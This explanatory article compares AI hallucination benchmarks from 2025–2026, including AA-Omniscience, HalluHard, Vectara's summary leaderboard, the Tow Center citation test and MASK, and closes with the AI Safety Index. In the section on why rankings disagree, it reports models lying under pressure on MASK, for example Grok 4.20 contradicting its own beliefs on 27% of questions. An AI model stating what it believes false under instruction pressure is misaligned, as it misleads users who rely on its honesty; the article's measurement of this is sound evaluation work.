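In March 2026 a claim circulated that xAI's Grok 4.20 hallucinated less than any other model, with a rate of 22%. In April, Artificial Analysis still ranked it near the top, with hallucination rates of 17% for an updated version, 22% for the original and 25% for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model, with 57% of its answers correct.

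The claim was true of this measure, but it did not mean that 22% of Grok's answers were false or that Grok knew the most. The third most accurate entry in April scored 56%, so Grok 4.20 can have answered at most about 56 questions in 100 correctly. It gave wrong answers to 22% of the remaining 44 or more, which is at least about 10 in every 100 questions.

Grok's strengths have changed from version to version. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that when the test launched, Grok 4 was the most accurate model and Anthropic's Claude models had the lowest hallucination rates. Grok 4.20 was then the most cautious model. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Grok 4.5, in July 2026, was more accurate but had a higher hallucination rate. That rate is not comparable with the 0.98% in xAI's model card, which comes from a different test.

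Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 improved in the opposite way that month. Its net score rose from 4 to 18, and its hallucination rate fell by 35 percentage points to 38%. Artificial Analysis attributes this to the model abstaining more often and describes its accuracy as roughly flat. The published figures imply that wrong answers fell from about 40 to 23 per hundred questions, while correct ones fell from about 44 to 41. That tradeoff is good for users, and it suggests that Meta taught the model to decline more often rather than teaching it more facts.

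A model can rank first on hallucination rate by declining to answer almost everything it doesn't know. In early September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page listed the lowest rate as 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters. Models that small store few facts, so it would answer very few questions.

In October the firm replaced the test with version 1.1. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the new version has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become too easy and the 600 that the firm had published. Scores from the two versions are therefore not directly comparable. The table gives results per 100 questions. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the published ones, and some rows don't add up to 100 because of rounding.

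| Model | Date | Version | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | July 2026 | 1 | about 41 | about 23 | about 37 | 38% | 18 |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 | 46 | about 28 | about 26 | 51% | about 18 |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 1 | 67 | about 24 | about 9 | about 73% | 43 |
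| Claude Fable 5.1 | November 2026 | 1.1 | 68 | about 22 | about 10 | about 69% | 46 |
| Google's Gemini 4 Carbon | November 2026 | 1.1 | about 59 | about 5 | about 37 | 11% | 54 |

Muse Spark 1.1 and Kimi K3 had the same net score, but K3 got more questions right and more wrong. Someone might prefer K3 if they can check the answers and Muse Spark if they can't. Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model on the list, but it guessed on most of the questions it couldn't answer. Gemini 4 Carbon answered fewer questions correctly than Fable but gave less than a quarter as many wrong answers.

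On 1 November 2026, no model from Meta, xAI or a Chinese developer ranked in the top three for net score, accuracy or hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Google, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere held all of those places. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, but its net score was not among the top three, the lowest of which was 46, so it answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly.

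The best scores have risen quickly. Claude 4.1 Opus led the original paper's ranking with a net score of 4.8. Soon afterwards, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Google's model had reached 13, mostly through higher accuracy. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 44 on the same version of the test. Artificial Analysis (2026) updated the grading in August, which raised scores slightly across several tests, but this could explain only a small part of the gain.

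Meta has released newer models since July. Artificial Analysis says on its *Muse Spark 1.3* page that the model is out of date and recommends Muse Wonder instead, so the Muse figures in the table can't be used to judge Meta's current assistant.

### HalluHard and claims that need a source

AA-Omniscience asks for short answers. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests long answers in three-turn conversations and requires the model to cite a source for each factual claim. The researchers, based in Lausanne and Tübingen, wrote 950 opening questions on law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another model asked two follow-up questions in each conversation.

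For the first three subjects, a judge model extracts claims from the answers, searches the web and reads the cited sources, including PDFs. It counts a claim as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support the claim. In the paper's example, a model correctly cites the SimpleQA paper but says the test includes time-sensitive questions. This counts as a hallucination because SimpleQA requires answers that don't change over time.

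For programming, the judge checks for invented software packages and functions, and one error makes the whole answer count as a hallucination. The table shows the February 2026 rates as percentages.

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
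| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning | 56.4 | 90.1 | 89.0 | 67.8 | 75.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning | 55.7 | 88.6 | 88.1 | 74.6 | 76.8 |
| Zhipu's GLM-4.7 with reasoning | 67.7 | 90.7 | 90.9 | 59.2 | 77.1 |
| Kimi K2 with reasoning | 70.0 | 93.5 | 95.0 | 61.8 | 80.1 |

The questions are deliberately hard, and a true claim counts as a hallucination if the model attaches the wrong source to it, so these numbers do not mean that three-quarters of what DeepSeek writes is false. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, cited a faulty reference for 38.6% of its claims about research papers, and 83.9% of them lacked support in the source. Web search cut these figures to 7.0% and 29.5%.

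Fan and colleagues ran the Chinese models without web search because the services they used did not offer it, so the fair comparison is with the American models that also ran without search. The gap was widest in programming, where DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM made something up in 59% to 75% of their answers, compared with 26% to 32% for the two American models. In research and medicine, nearly every model failed most of the time without search.

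A gap of a point or two in the table, like the one between DeepSeek and GLM, is well within the judge's uncertainty. Two postgraduates checked more than 120 claims by hand, all from the research questions. The judge's verdicts matched theirs 97.0% of the time on whether the source was real, but only 87.9% of the time on whether it supported the claim.

Models also repeated their own mistakes. Between 3% and 20% of the faulty references in a first answer reappeared later in the conversation. In programming, however, errors fell over the three turns because the requests became narrower.

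In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions about obscure or invented subjects. The models usually declined to answer when an artwork or paper did not exist, and often guessed when it was real but little known. The researchers suggest that such little-known subjects leave a faint trace in training text, which gives the model some chance of guessing correctly. Reasoning made GPT-5.2 decline more often, but DeepSeek tended to decline less often with it.

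The test did not include Grok, Muse or Qwen. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu have all replaced the models it included, so the results show where they stood at the start of 2026.

### Summaries and news citations

Vectara, a company that sells search software, runs a leaderboard that tests how faithfully models summarise a document. Each model must use only the facts in the document, and a program trained to detect unsupported statements checks each summary. The model does not need to know anything about the subject, so the test measures what HalluLens calls intrinsic hallucination.

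In early 2025 DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 added unsupported material to 14.3% of its summaries, compared with 3.9% for the ordinary model V3. A summary can fail this test even if the added material is true, for example if an article says that a company is based in Lyon and the summary adds that Lyon is in France. That may not matter to a casual reader, but a lawyer summarising a contract needs to know that every statement comes from the contract. DeepSeek later claimed that R1-0528 hallucinated less on this kind of task.

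The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University ran a test closer to everyday use in March 2025. Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar gave 200 excerpts from news articles to each of eight chatbots with web search, and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. More than 60% of the 1,600 answers were wrong. Perplexity did best, with 37% wrong, while Grok 3, then in a test version, got 94% wrong. In 154 of its 200 answers, Grok 3 linked to a page that did not exist. DeepSeek named the wrong publisher for 115 of the 200 excerpts.

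The excerpts were easy to find with an ordinary search engine, so missing knowledge does not explain the failures. The results depended on each product's search system as well as its model, and all of these products have changed since. Even so, the results are one reason for Grok's users to open the links it gives them, especially as it often names no source when it checks facts on X.

### Why the rankings disagree

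DeepSeek's models show how much the ranking depends on the test. The table compares its ordinary models with its reasoning models. Model versions differ between rows, and lower is better in every row.

| Test | What it counts | Ordinary model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectara, early 2025 | Summaries with unsupported material | 3.9% (V3) | 14.3% (R1) |
| MASK, March 2025 | Answers that contradict the model's belief | 53.5% (V3) | 42.9% (R1) |
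| HalluHard, February 2026 | Claims or programs with unsupported content | 75.8% (V3.2) | 76.8% (V3.2) |

R1 did worse than V3 on Vectara's leaderboard, which measures how well models keep to a text, but it lied less often on MASK, where its beliefs were also more accurate. The tests measure different abilities, so a buyer could reasonably choose either model.

Recalling a fact depends mostly on what a model learned in training, so large models tend to do well on accuracy. Staying faithful to a document requires a model to leave out what it already knows. Lying under pressure depends on whether the model contradicts what it believes when its instructions favour another answer. Knowing more facts or having a search tool doesn't prevent that.

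The same distinction explains the two Muse Spark results. When a model guesses at an obscure fact, it usually has no stable belief to contradict, so the guess counts as a hallucination on AA-Omniscience but not as a lie on MASK. Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate among the large companies' models in early spring 2026, yet it lied on 27% of the questions in xAI's modified version of MASK.

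Of these tests, MASK comes closest to measuring honesty rather than accuracy, but most of its outside results for the developers covered here are from 2025. The newer scores for Muse Spark and Grok come from Meta and xAI themselves.

Competitors' tests have a similar problem. Even if a company tests a rival's model fairly, it chooses which tests to run and how to prompt the model. Anthropic compared Grok 4.20 with its own models in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 (2026), and xAI compares Grok with Claude in its own cards.

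### What the AI Safety Index grades

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, grades companies rather than models in its AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Meta, Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba scored in the D range. Zhipu and DeepSeek had received an F in the July 2025 edition, which did not include Alibaba.

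A panel of independent experts grades each company on its risk assessment, current harms, safety framework, plans for controlling very advanced AI, governance and information sharing. Honesty is not one of the six areas. The experts rely on public documents and an optional questionnaire for companies.

The grades measure whether a company has prepared for serious risks, and told the public how, more than whether its chatbot tells the truth. A company that publishes little will therefore get a low grade even if its models rarely deceive anyone. The grades also predate the safety frameworks that Meta and xAI published in 2026.
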